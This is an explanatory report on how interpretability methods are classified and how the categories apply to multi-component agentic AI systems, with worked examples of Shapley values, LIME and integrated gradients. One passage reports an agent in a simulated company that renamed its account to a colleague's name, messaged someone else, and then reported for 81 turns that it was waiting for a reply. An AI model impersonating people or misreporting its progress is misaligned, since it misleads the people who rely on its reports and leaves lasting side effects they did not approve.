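# How interpretability methods are classified, and how the categories apply to agentic systems with many components

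## What there is to explain in a model and in an agentic system

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a machine-learning system behaves as it does. Such a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote, so even its builders often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. It can also get the right answer for the wrong reason, so good results are not enough to explain its behaviour. One image-recognition system from 2017, for example, identified pictures of horses by detecting a copyright tag that happened to appear on them.

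Researchers built most interpretability methods for a single trained model that takes one input and returns one output. Many newer systems combine one or more language models with search tools, databases and stored notes, and take dozens of steps before anyone can judge the result. An explanation must account for different things in each case.

### A trained model

A trained model is a function, y = f(x), that turns an input x into an output y. Suppose an airline has a model that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The input is a list of *features*, x = [x₁, x₂, …], which are the pieces of information the model receives, such as the scheduled hour, the wind speed, and how late the aircraft arrived from its previous flight. The output is the probability of a delay. The features of an image are its pixels, and those of a text are its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language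 model splits the text into.

The function comes from *training examples*. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes these as a set {x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾}, here n past flights whose outcomes the airline knows. The model also has *parameters*, written θ, the adjustable numbers that determine how it gets from input to output. Training changes θ step by step to reduce a loss L(θ), which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. Afterwards the parameters normally stay fixed, so the model uses the same θ for every new flight.

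*Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way from x to y. Unlike the parameters, they differ from one flight to the next. The model's *internal parts*, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, are the pieces of the computation that produce the activations. An explanation of a single output could therefore cite something in at least three places: the input, the training data, or the computation between input and output.

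A language model is a function of the same sort. Its input is the text so far, and its output is a probability for each possible next token. It writes whole sentences by repeatedly adding a token to the text and running again. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) still classes such a model as a single predictor if people judge its behaviour one prediction at a time. A *standalone model* is a single trained model judged in this way, on one output for one input. The term describes how a model is used, so the same language model can be standalone in one product and one module among several in another.

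### Interpretability, explainability and faithfulness

Authors disagree on whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors argue that interpretable models, whose mechanisms people can inspect, are explainable by default. Others argue that explainable models are interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. A third group uses the words as synonyms. *Transparent AI* (2025), a whitepaper on industrial practice, distinguishes the two, relating interpretability to how a model works internally and explainability to why it made a particular decision.

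Practitioners are also split. Of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 considered the terms interchangeable. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues note in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) that the wider literature often does the same. From here on, this report uses the two terms as synonyms because the same methods appear under both.

*Faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the behaviour, matters more. Suppose the delay model flags a flight because the aircraft came in late, but the dispatcher's screen gives wind as the reason. On a stormy day the dispatcher will find that explanation convincing, even though it is unfaithful. Zhu and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 study by Tessa Han and others, distinguish faithfulness from alignment, which is how well an explanation matches what its reader already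 knows. Laypeople in that study based their trust on faithfulness and domain experts on alignment, so an expert's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Language models make the problem worse, because they will give fluent reasons for anything they have done. As Chaduvula and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that those reasons drove the decision.

### An agentic system

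The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is, but that most agents plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. It defines an agentic system as software consisting of one or more such agents. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) uses "agentic AI" more narrowly, for several specialised agents that coordinate with one another, and calls a single tool-using program an "AI agent".

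The broader sense is more useful for explanation, because even a single agent that calls a tool and acts on the result departs from the one-input, one-output pattern. Here, *agentic system* therefore means a system in which one or more language models plan, call tools, keep memory and act over many steps.

The literature uses "component" in two incompatible ways. Zhang and colleagues use it for neurons, attention heads, layers and other pieces of one network. Zhu and colleagues use it for the perception, memory, planning and action modules of a whole system, and IMDA lists the entire language model as one component alongside its instructions, memory and tools. Two papers on "component-level" explanation may therefore explain entirely different things. From here on, *component* always means a module of an agentic system, such as an agent, a tool, a memory store or an orchestrator (the module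 that assigns work to the others), and *internal part* means a piece of a model.

An agentic system runs in a loop. At step t, the system is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, such as a tool call or a message. It then receives an observation oₜ, which leads to the next state. Chaduvula and colleagues write the whole run as a *trajectory*, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), ending in a final state, and define success and failure over the full sequence.

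*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, divides the state into the world, meaning the databases behind the tools, and the history, meaning everything the agent and user have done, seen and written so far. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the older test it builds on, hides the database from the agent, which can read or change it only through tool calls. The agent's information about a booking can therefore stop matching the actual booking.

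An *execution record* is the log of a trajectory: messages, tool calls, tool results and changes of state. Many authors call it a trace, and Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for the same complete record. It is useful to distinguish the run from its log because logs have gaps. According to Zhu and colleagues, few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or of what passes between agents. Even a full log can mislead a reader who relies on the agent's final message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

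### A rebooking that fails at the last step

One of the cases in Yao and colleagues' airline test concerns a traveller who wants to change a basic-economy flight. The airline's policy forbids it, and the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. An invented assistant for the same job will serve as the running example. It has five components:

- a planner, which is a language model that breaks the request into tasks and decides what to do next;
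- a retriever, which searches the airline's documents;
- a memory store, which keeps facts for later steps;
- a tool executor, which calls the reservation system;
- a checker, which is a second language model that reviews a proposed change before it goes out.

A traveller with a basic-economy ticket asks the assistant to move her Tuesday flight to Thursday. The airline's document collection still contains an outdated version of the fare rules, which allows such changes for $75. In the initial state s₀, the memory store is empty and the ticket cannot be changed.

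| Step | Action | Observation | What the next state contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The planner asks the retriever for the rules on changing a basic-economy ticket | The retriever returns the superseded rules | A false belief: the ticket is changeable for $75 |
| 1 | The planner writes "changeable, $75 fee" to the memory store | The store confirms the entry | The same belief, now without its source or date |
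| 2 | The tool executor searches for Thursday flights | Three flights have free seats | A plan to move the traveller to the 9:40 departure |
| 3 | The planner submits the plan to the checker | The checker compares the plan with the stored note and approves it | An approved change, ready to send |
| 4 | The tool executor sends the change to the reservation system | The system rejects it, because the fare does not permit changes | An unchanged booking and a failed task |

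The error occurs at step 0, but nothing looks wrong until step 4. Someone who examined only the final step would see a well-formed tool call that the reservation system rejected. The checker worked as designed, since the plan and the note agreed. Chaduvula and colleagues call this pattern a "slow failure", in which early steps look reasonable while inconsistencies build up, until a final tool call cannot be recovered.

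Real runs can be messier. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) examines a 49-step run from the airline part of *τ²-Bench*. A customer with a $200 budget wanted to upgrade to business class, which would have cost $408 for both flights. At step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152, although its instructions stated that all flights in a reservation must share a cabin class. Two steps later the booking tool priced both flights in business class at $725 in total, which exceeded the balance on the customer's gift card. The agent treated this as a payment problem, repeatedly tried other ways to pay, and finally handed the customer to a human. Someone reading the log backwards would find a string of payment errors long before reaching the offer to upgrade one flight, which the rules didn't allow.

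How early such errors occur depends on the task and on how the error is defined. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, marking the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run. In a fifty-step run, that would mean an error at about step 9 and a gap of more than thirty steps. Qi and colleagues, however, found that the critical error often came in the middle or later in their collection of 486 failed service and coding runs. They defined the error slightly differently, as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and their agents spent the opening steps gathering information before they decided anything.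 Both accounts describe a delay between error and symptom.

### Four questions about one run

Different people could ask "why?" about the failed rebooking and want quite different answers.

An engineer who maintains the search index might ask why the retriever ranked the superseded rules above the current ones. The retriever is a model with an input and an output, so the answer can be a score for each word in the query. Perhaps the word "changing" counted heavily, and the old page repeats it more often than the current one. This method, called *feature attribution*, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output.

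The planner treated "move my flight" as a request to change the ticket, although cancelling it and buying a new seat would also have put the traveller on a Thursday plane. To explain this choice, one could look for the training conversations that led the planner to interpret the request that way, or for similar requests that it handled differently. One could also test whether it would have chosen another route if she had asked to cancel Tuesday's flight and book one for Thursday. *Example-based explanations* use training examples, similar cases or altered cases like these.

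The checker raises the different question of how it got from the proposal to its approval. It may have evaluated the fare class and classified it as harmless, or it may only have matched the plan against the note. A list of influential words would not show which happened. An investigator would have to examine the checker's activations, or its written reasoning if it produced any, though that reasoning may not be faithful. The result would be a *process-level explanation*, an account of how one model arrived at its output.

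The airline's operations manager will probably ask how an old document led to a rejected booking, which is a question about the whole system rather than any single model. The retriever supplied a false rule, the memory store kept it without a date, and the checker consulted the store when it could have consulted the rules. A *system-level explanation* is an account of how several components, interacting over a trajectory, produced an outcome. This one points to repairs in how the components share information, such as storing a source and date with every fact. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations need their own category or whether the older methods will be enough once they score tools, agents and steps.

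Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run in which most of the harm came from the connections between steps. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues remark that no single step is a familiar model error. The account kept its new name after the run ended, and resetting the agent's memory would not have changed it back.

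These four labels are not an agreed standard, and the literature uses many names for the methods they cover. Chaduvula and colleagues divide much the same range of methods into nine families, with separate ones for attention analysis, tracing an output to retrieved evidence, and checking faithfulness. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), which approaches agents from interface design, proposes "action-process explanations" that show what a system did, in what order and why. Despite the word "process", most of that falls under system-level explanation as defined above. Some methods also fit under more than one label. Zhong gives the example of altered-case explanations that use feature scores to choose what to alter, which belong under both the feature and example labels. Researchers also sort methods by other properties, such as whether they need access to a model's internals.

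## Classification by how a method works and whom it serves

The oldest way to classify interpretability methods is by their own properties. Almost every scheme classifies them by whether the model is understandable as built or needs explaining afterwards, how much access to the model the method requires, and whether the method explains one decision or the model's general behaviour. Much of the vocabulary comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) and from *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues. A *black box* here is a model whose reasoning people cannot follow.

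### Transparent by design or explained afterwards

An airline could predict delays with a *decision tree*, a model that applies a series of tests to each flight, such as whether the aircraft arrived more than 30 minutes late and, if so, whether the departure is after 6 p.m. Anyone can follow the tests that led to a prediction. Researchers call such models *intrinsically interpretable*, *ante-hoc* or *transparent*. If the airline used a large neural network instead, it would need a *post hoc* method, which produces an explanation of a model after training. The two categories differ in whether the explanation is the predicting model itself or something made separately to account for it.

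Lipton, who introduced the split with the warning that it is "not absolute", found three different ideas behind the word "transparent":

- *Simulatability*: a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as each question in the delay tree does.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

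A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its training is well understood, but nobody could work through one with thousands of features by hand. The weights can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features that indicate who is elderly or has a weak immune system. Lipton concluded that no model is interpretable merely because of its type, and that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

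The argument for post hoc methods is that they leave the model unchanged, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. Lipton warned that developers may optimise for explanations that are plausible but wrong. He compared this with admissions decisions that officials attribute to an applicant's "leadership" when the real basis is race or gender. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that most problems have a satisfactory transparent solution if someone spends the time to find it, and that high-stakes decisions should therefore not rest on opaque models. Her argument depends on a transparent alternative being available, and no small transparent model comes close to matching a language model on the open-ended language tasks that agentic systems perform.

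### Inputs and outputs, or the internals

A *model-agnostic* method works on any kind of model, and a *model-specific* method works only on the kind it was built for. Guidotti and colleagues classify a method as agnostic if it only sends inputs to the model and records the outputs, regardless of what its inventors intended, and as specific if it uses anything about how the model is built.

Their survey includes an example of each. Trepan, a method from 1996, explains a neural network by querying it with as many inputs as needed and growing a decision tree that reproduces its outputs. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it could imitate any model, although its inventors presented it as a way to explain neural networks. A 1998 method by Chipman and colleagues explains a large collection of decision trees by measuring how much the trees differ, grouping similar ones and presenting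 a typical tree from each group. That procedure can't be applied to a neural network, which contains no trees to compare.

Guidotti and colleagues judge an imitation by its *fidelity*, or how well its outputs match those of the original model. Accuracy compares outputs with what happened. If the delay model is wrong about 10 flights in 100, a perfect imitation would be wrong about the same 10, so its accuracy would be 90 per cent and its fidelity 100 per cent. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because an imitation can match every output while computing it differently. It might predict delays from the departure hour when the original relies on late arrivals, and the two would agree for as long as late arrivals coincided with evening departures.

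### One decision or overall behaviour

A *global* explanation lets a person follow the reasoning behind every possible outcome, while a *local* explanation gives the reasons for one decision. In the notation of Guidotti and colleagues, a global method takes a black box b and a dataset D and returns an understandable model c that imitates b, written f(b, D) = c. A local method must also take the record x that someone wants explained. The whole delay tree is a global explanation, and the branch that Tuesday's flight followed is a local one.

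People easily read too much into local explanations. Lipton's example is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that would most affect a model's output if they changed. Moving a single pixel can produce a very different map, so people can learn little from one map about how the model treats other images. Some researchers have therefore proposed an intermediate level, the *cohort*, for explanations that cover a group of similar cases, such as all evening departures in winter.

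### Four methods on the three axes

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes small changes to one input and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the input features by a rule from game theory. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the image regions that contributed to an image-recognition network's answer. It uses the network's *gradients*, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations.

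| Method | Built in or post hoc | Access it needs | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Built in when the tree makes the predictions; post hoc when it imitates another model | As an imitation, inputs and outputs (Trepan) or internals (Chipman and colleagues) | The whole model, or one prediction if the reader follows a single branch |
| LIME | Post hoc | Inputs and outputs | One prediction |
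| SHAP | Post hoc | Inputs and outputs in the general version; the trees' structure in Tree SHAP | One prediction, or overall behaviour when someone combines the scores from many |
| Grad-CAM | Post hoc | Activations and gradients | One prediction |

Only LIME and Grad-CAM have a single position on each axis. The decision tree falls on both sides of all three axes because the term names a form that an explanation can take, while the axes describe how someone uses it. Even LIME fits less neatly than its row suggests, because it is a post hoc method that produces a small linear model, the kind of model people call transparent. SHAP is a family of methods that share a scoring rule. One of them, Tree SHAP, gets its speed by using the structure of tree-based models, so "SHAP is model-agnostic" is true of only some versions.

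### Why published schemes disagree

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways to build a taxonomy. Some papers sort methods by functioning, meaning how a method gets its information, such as by altering inputs or reading gradients. Others sort by result, such as feature scores, a simplified model or a set of examples. A third group uses separate dimensions like the three axes above, and one proposal has more than 30 dimensions. The rest combine all three approaches in one diagram.

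Different schemes can classify the same method differently. Speith found LIME under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance". All three labels are correct, but they describe different parts of the procedure: LIME fits a simplified model, called a surrogate, and uses that model's weights as feature scores. Other conflicts are harder to justify. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both score the inputs of a neural network, but one taxonomy classes DeepLIFT as a method that perturbs the input and integrated gradients as one that does not, while another does the reverse.

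Speith is most critical of the mixed diagrams, which present "simplification", "feature relevance", "visual" and "local" as alternatives, although LIME arguably fits all four. Some of these diagrams also have no place for model-specific methods that give local or visual explanations, such as Grad-CAM, which does both. Speith proposes keeping the dimensions separate, letting a method take more than one value on each, and adding dimensions for functioning, result and output format.

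The three axes hold up fairly well against this criticism, and Speith found more agreement on them than on anything else. One can settle most questions about them by examining the method, without asking who will read the explanation. Engineers can also use them to work out which methods are feasible. For example, a company that rents a model over the internet can send it queries but cannot see its gradients, so it cannot use Grad-CAM. The axes also help show how an explanation may go wrong, since a method that doesn't use the model's internals has less evidence connecting its explanation to what the model computed.

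### Sorting by the question and the reader

An airline could know all this and still not know what to tell a passenger. LIME might show that the late inbound aircraft added 0.3 to the predicted probability of delay, which could help an analyst but be useless to a passenger deciding when to leave for the airport. Many researchers think classification should start from what people want to know.

Guidotti and colleagues already listed the reader's expertise and available time among the dimensions of interpretability, since someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone reviewing a loan. But they found that few methods took expertise into account, and that nobody had run real experiments on how long an explanation takes to understand. Speith describes a later proposal that links readers to the technical axes. Under this proposal, a person refused a loan will want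 a local explanation, a regulator concerned about discrimination will want the general pattern, and a developer may want the internals.

For agentic systems, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, build a whole classification out of five questions:

- *What* should people be able to inspect? The candidates are the system's goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool calls, policies and outcomes.
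- *Why* do they need it? An explanation may have to be faithful, useful, legally sufficient, stable, fair or open to audit.
- *How* will they get it? Methods may be intrinsic, post hoc, mechanistic (examining a model's internals), operational (signed logs and replays) or social (dialogue and appeals).
- *When* do they need it? It may be before deployment, during a run or after the outcome.
- *Who* are they? The scheme distinguishes end users, developers, auditors, regulators and other people the system affects.

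The answer to "who" is meant to determine how much the system's operator discloses and in what form. The operator could use one execution record to produce a plain summary for the user, a full debugging log for the developer and a signed copy for the auditor. The older categories, "intrinsic" and "post hoc", remain under "how", which is now one of five questions. Raza and colleagues present the scheme without testing it on a deployed system or on users, so it is unknown whether these tailored accounts improve people's understanding.

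Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, go further and make the user part of the method. In "agentic interpretability", a language model actively helps a user to understand it over several turns of conversation, by keeping track of what the user knows and adjusting its explanations accordingly. The term does not mean interpreting agents. One of their hypothetical examples is a chess-playing language model that works out which ideas a player has mastered and sets puzzles that go slightly beyond those ideas. They contrast this approach with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals and produce a fixed output such as a heat map or a list of training examples.

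Kim and colleagues argue that models may come to use concepts no human has, and that a fixed product is a poor way to learn a difficult concept. They acknowledge that conversation is an inefficient way to find everything that matters about a model, that it depends on the model's cooperation, and that experiments are hard to reproduce because every user has a different conversation. They say inspective methods may be a better fit for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, then checking its account against the effects.

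The strongest argument for classifying methods by reader is that an explanation can have all the right technical properties and still not address what the reader wanted to know. Lipton similarly wrote that papers offering post hoc explanations should fix a clear objective and show that they achieve it. But readers are poor judges of whether an explanation is true, so a scheme that rewards their satisfaction would reward the persuasive falsehoods that worried him. Knowing who the reader is can settle which question to answer and how to phrase the answer, but judging the evidence for that answer requires knowing how the method works.

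### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a *deployer*, the organisation using an AI system, makes a decision on the basis of the system's output. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused flight change would probably not meet these conditions.

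The article does not mention any technique, and none of the four methods in the table would satisfy it alone. A rejected job applicant given a list of SHAP scores would learn which parts of the application affected the model's output, but not whether a recruiter also read the application or could have overruled the model. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

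The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the Act but not Article 86. However, it moved the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that date for Annex III systems and does not mention Article 86. Since the right covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it before then.

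### The axes applied to the rebooking assistant

All three axes assume a single model that makes a single decision. The rebooking assistant has several models and took five steps to fail.

The meaning of "transparent by design" changes for agentic systems, because Raza and colleagues count built-in reasoning traces and explicit plans as intrinsic transparency. By that standard the assistant would qualify if the planner wrote out its plan at every step, even though the planner and the checker are both opaque language models. By Lipton's tests, the execution record is transparent but the models that produced it are not. A person can read the five-step record in a minute, and each component has a plain description, such as "compares the plan with the stored note", but nobody could work through the planner's calculations or prove that the same request would lead to the same run tomorrow. Speith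 makes a related point about neural networks, where publishing every weight makes a network transparent in a sense without making it understandable. The same would be true of a complete log that ran to 10,000 lines. The planner's written plan may also be unfaithful, and Raza and colleagues accept that in high-stakes cases one should check such accounts against logs or the model's internals.

Whether a method needs access to "internals" depends on whether the term refers to the whole system or to one component. Suppose an engineer reruns the failed request but replaces the note in the memory store with "not changeable". The note is internal to the assistant as a whole, and a traveller who sees only the chat window could not alter it, but for the checker it is part of the input. The experiment therefore requires access to the inside of the system but not of any model, so an engineer who rents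 both language models from an outside company could still run it.

Querying an agentic system can also do harm. LIME and Trepan rely on sending a model large numbers of artificial inputs, which is harmless when the model only returns a probability. Guidotti and colleagues noted that an investigator might not be free to query a black box at will, but set the issue aside because the literature had little on it. The issue is unavoidable with an agentic system, because each query runs the system and may cancel somebody's flight. The engineer would need a copy of the reservation system to experiment on, and would have to repeat each query several times to separate the effect of changing the input from ordinary variation between runs.

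The local/global axis is the hardest to apply, because "one decision" could mean at least three things. It could be a single step, such as the checker's approval at step 3. It could be a whole run, in which case an explanation of the failed rebooking has to cover the outdated rules, the undated note and the approval together. It could also be a cohort of runs, as when the operations manager wants to know why basic-economy requests have failed all month. To her, an explanation of one run is local because it concerns one traveller, but it is much broader than an explanation of one step. Global explanations can also describe either one component's general behaviour ("the checker accepts whatever is in the memory store") or the system's ("outdated documents lead to rejected bookings"). An explanation of an agentic system should therefore specify the unit it covers, because "local" alone does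 not identify one.

Classifying methods by reader works better here, up to a point. The traveller needs to know that her fare does not permit changes and that she could cancel and buy another seat. The search engineer needs the query and the version of the document that came back. Raza and colleagues recommend that the operator keep references to the retrieved documents with the system's beliefs, and such a record would have shown that the $75 fee came from a superseded page. A conversation of the kind Kim and colleagues propose would be less reliable. If the traveller asked the planner why it had tried to change her ticket, it could truthfully reply that its notes gave a $75 fee. But even an honest and cooperative planner could not explain why the retriever had ranked the old page first, because that happened in another component.

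Very different explanations can fall into the same class even when the engineer has fixed the boundary, the unit and the reader. To explain the checker's approval, she could run LIME on the plan and the note, or look for the smallest change to the note that would have made the checker refuse. Both methods are post hoc, use only the checker's inputs and outputs, and explain a single step, but LIME produces feature scores while the second method produces an altered note.

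## Classification by what the output is traced to

LIME would trace the checker's approval to words in the plan and the stored note. An engineer could instead trace the approval to the checker's training examples or to particular neurons in the checker. Zhang and colleagues classify methods by what they trace an output to. They argue that three groups of researchers, working separately and with different vocabularies, have all been trying to score the possible causes of an output, and that the groups differ mainly in which causes they score.

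### Three targets and three techniques

An *attribution* method takes one output, f(x), and gives each candidate cause a number. Zhang and colleagues use a different letter for each kind of cause:

- φᵢ(x) is the score of input feature xᵢ, such as a loan applicant's income;
- ψⱼ(x) is the score of training example x⁽ʲ⁾, such as a past loan;
- γₖ(x) is the score of internal part cₖ, such as a neuron or a layer.

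Researchers obtain these scores with three techniques. *Perturbation* means changing or removing a candidate cause and measuring how the output changes. *Gradients* estimate the effect of a small change without making it. *Linear approximation* means fitting a weighted sum to the results of many changes and using the weights as scores. Targets and techniques together form a grid:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal parts |
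|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion, SHAP | Leave-one-out retraining, Data Shapley | Activation patching, Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | Influence functions, TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

The methods in each row work similarly. Occlusion hides part of an input, leave-one-out retraining omits one training example, and activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. In the bottom row, LIME fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which features are present, and Datamodels fits one that predicts it from which examples were in the training set.

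Zhang and colleagues also give a finer version of the grid and treat its empty cells as research ideas. For example, researchers have used second-order gradients, which measure how the gradients change, to score features and training examples but not internal parts.

The techniques are clearest in the column for input features, where a small example is enough to compare them. Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's income and credit history to estimate the probability that the bank should approve a loan. It returns 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with history alone and 0.9 with both. How much of the 0.9 is due to each feature?

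### Occlusion

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced occlusion for images in 2014. They covered part of a picture with a grey square and measured how much the prediction changed. In the loan example, hiding income lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, so income scores 0.5. Hiding history instead lowers it to 0.5, so history scores 0.4.

These scores add up to 0.9, but together the two features raised the output by only 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Income alone adds 0.3 and history alone adds 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when the model has both. Occlusion counts this joint effect twice, because removing either feature destroys it. Occlusion can also undercount. If two features carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even if the prediction depends entirely on that information.

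### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, avoids both problems by considering every order in which the features could arrive:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| History, then income | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | **0.4** | **0.3** |

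The scores now add up to 0.7, the amount there was to explain. For d features, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two features, each set has a weight of one half, which gives the averages in the table.

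The case for this formula rests on four conditions, or axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out as follows:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the total to be divided.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never adds anything scores zero.
- *Additivity*: if the quantity to be divided is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

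Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies all four axioms, and the loan example shows why. The 0.7 splits into 0.3 that requires only income, 0.2 that requires only history and 0.2 that requires both. The dummy axiom gives the 0.3 entirely to income and the history-only 0.2 entirely to history. Symmetry and efficiency divide the joint 0.2 equally between the two features. Additivity allows the pieces to be summed, giving 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for income and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for history.

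In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction as a base value plus one score per feature. They also proved that, among all methods of this form, only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

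Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features requires evaluating all 2ᵈ sets of features, which is more than a million evaluations for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression weights are chosen so that using every set would give the exact Shapley values.

### LIME

LIME also fits a weighted sum to versions of the input with some features switched off, but it is designed to be most accurate close to the original. It chooses the simple model g that minimises

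L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L is the error of g in reproducing the outputs of f. The weighting π makes errors count more on versions close to the original, and Ω penalizes complexity, which keeps the list of features short.

For the loan, g has the form b + w₁ × (income present) + w₂ × (history present). Suppose there is no penalty and each removed feature halves a version's weight. The best fit then gives income 0.43 and history 0.33. These scores are higher than the Shapley values because versions close to the full application, where the joint effect appears, count for more. With equal weights the scores would be 0.4 and 0.3, so the difference comes entirely from the definition of "close". The fitted sum gives 0.88 for the full application instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for this kind of mismatch, which they traced to weights chosen by rule of thumb.

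### Integrated gradients

A gradient at the applicant's own values measures the effect of a very small change there, which can be misleading. If a model's output has levelled off at high incomes, the gradient for a rich applicant is close to zero even when income is the reason for the approval. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a *baseline* x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, to the real input x:

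φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the applicant. The integral averages the gradient along the way, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved.

Applying this to the loan requires model outputs for intermediate values. One function that fits all four numbers is f = 0.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂, where x₁ is income, x₂ is history and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (the applicant's value). The gradient for income is 0.3 + 0.2x₂, which rises from 0.3 to 0.5 along the line and averages 0.4. The gradient for history averages 0.3. These averages match the Shapley values here, though the two methods can differ for other functions. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*.

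### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with a missing input, so running one "without income" means replacing the income with another value. Three substitutes are common, and the choice between them can matter as much as the formula.

One option is to replace missing features with a fixed value. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for image models and a vector of zeros for text models. Another option is to average the model's output over the incomes of other applicants, whatever their credit histories. This may combine a high earner's salary with an 18-year-old's credit history, and the model's output for such an unlikely applicant may mean very little. The third option is to average only over people who share the applicant's known features. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can assign importance to features the model ignores. Suppose the model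 uses only income, and a long credit history always accompanies a high income in the bank's data. Knowing the history then reveals the income, so the two features get equal scores, even though changing the history would not affect the output. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of average are sure to agree only when the features are independent.

Changing the baseline can change the answer even more. In the loan example, the baseline was someone with neither income nor credit history. If the baseline is instead someone with the applicant's income but no credit history, integrated gradients gives income a score of 0 and history a score of 0.4, even though the model, applicant and method are the same. Sarpong and Commey make this point with f = x₁x₂, where a similar change of baseline turns scores of ½ and ½ into 0 and 1.

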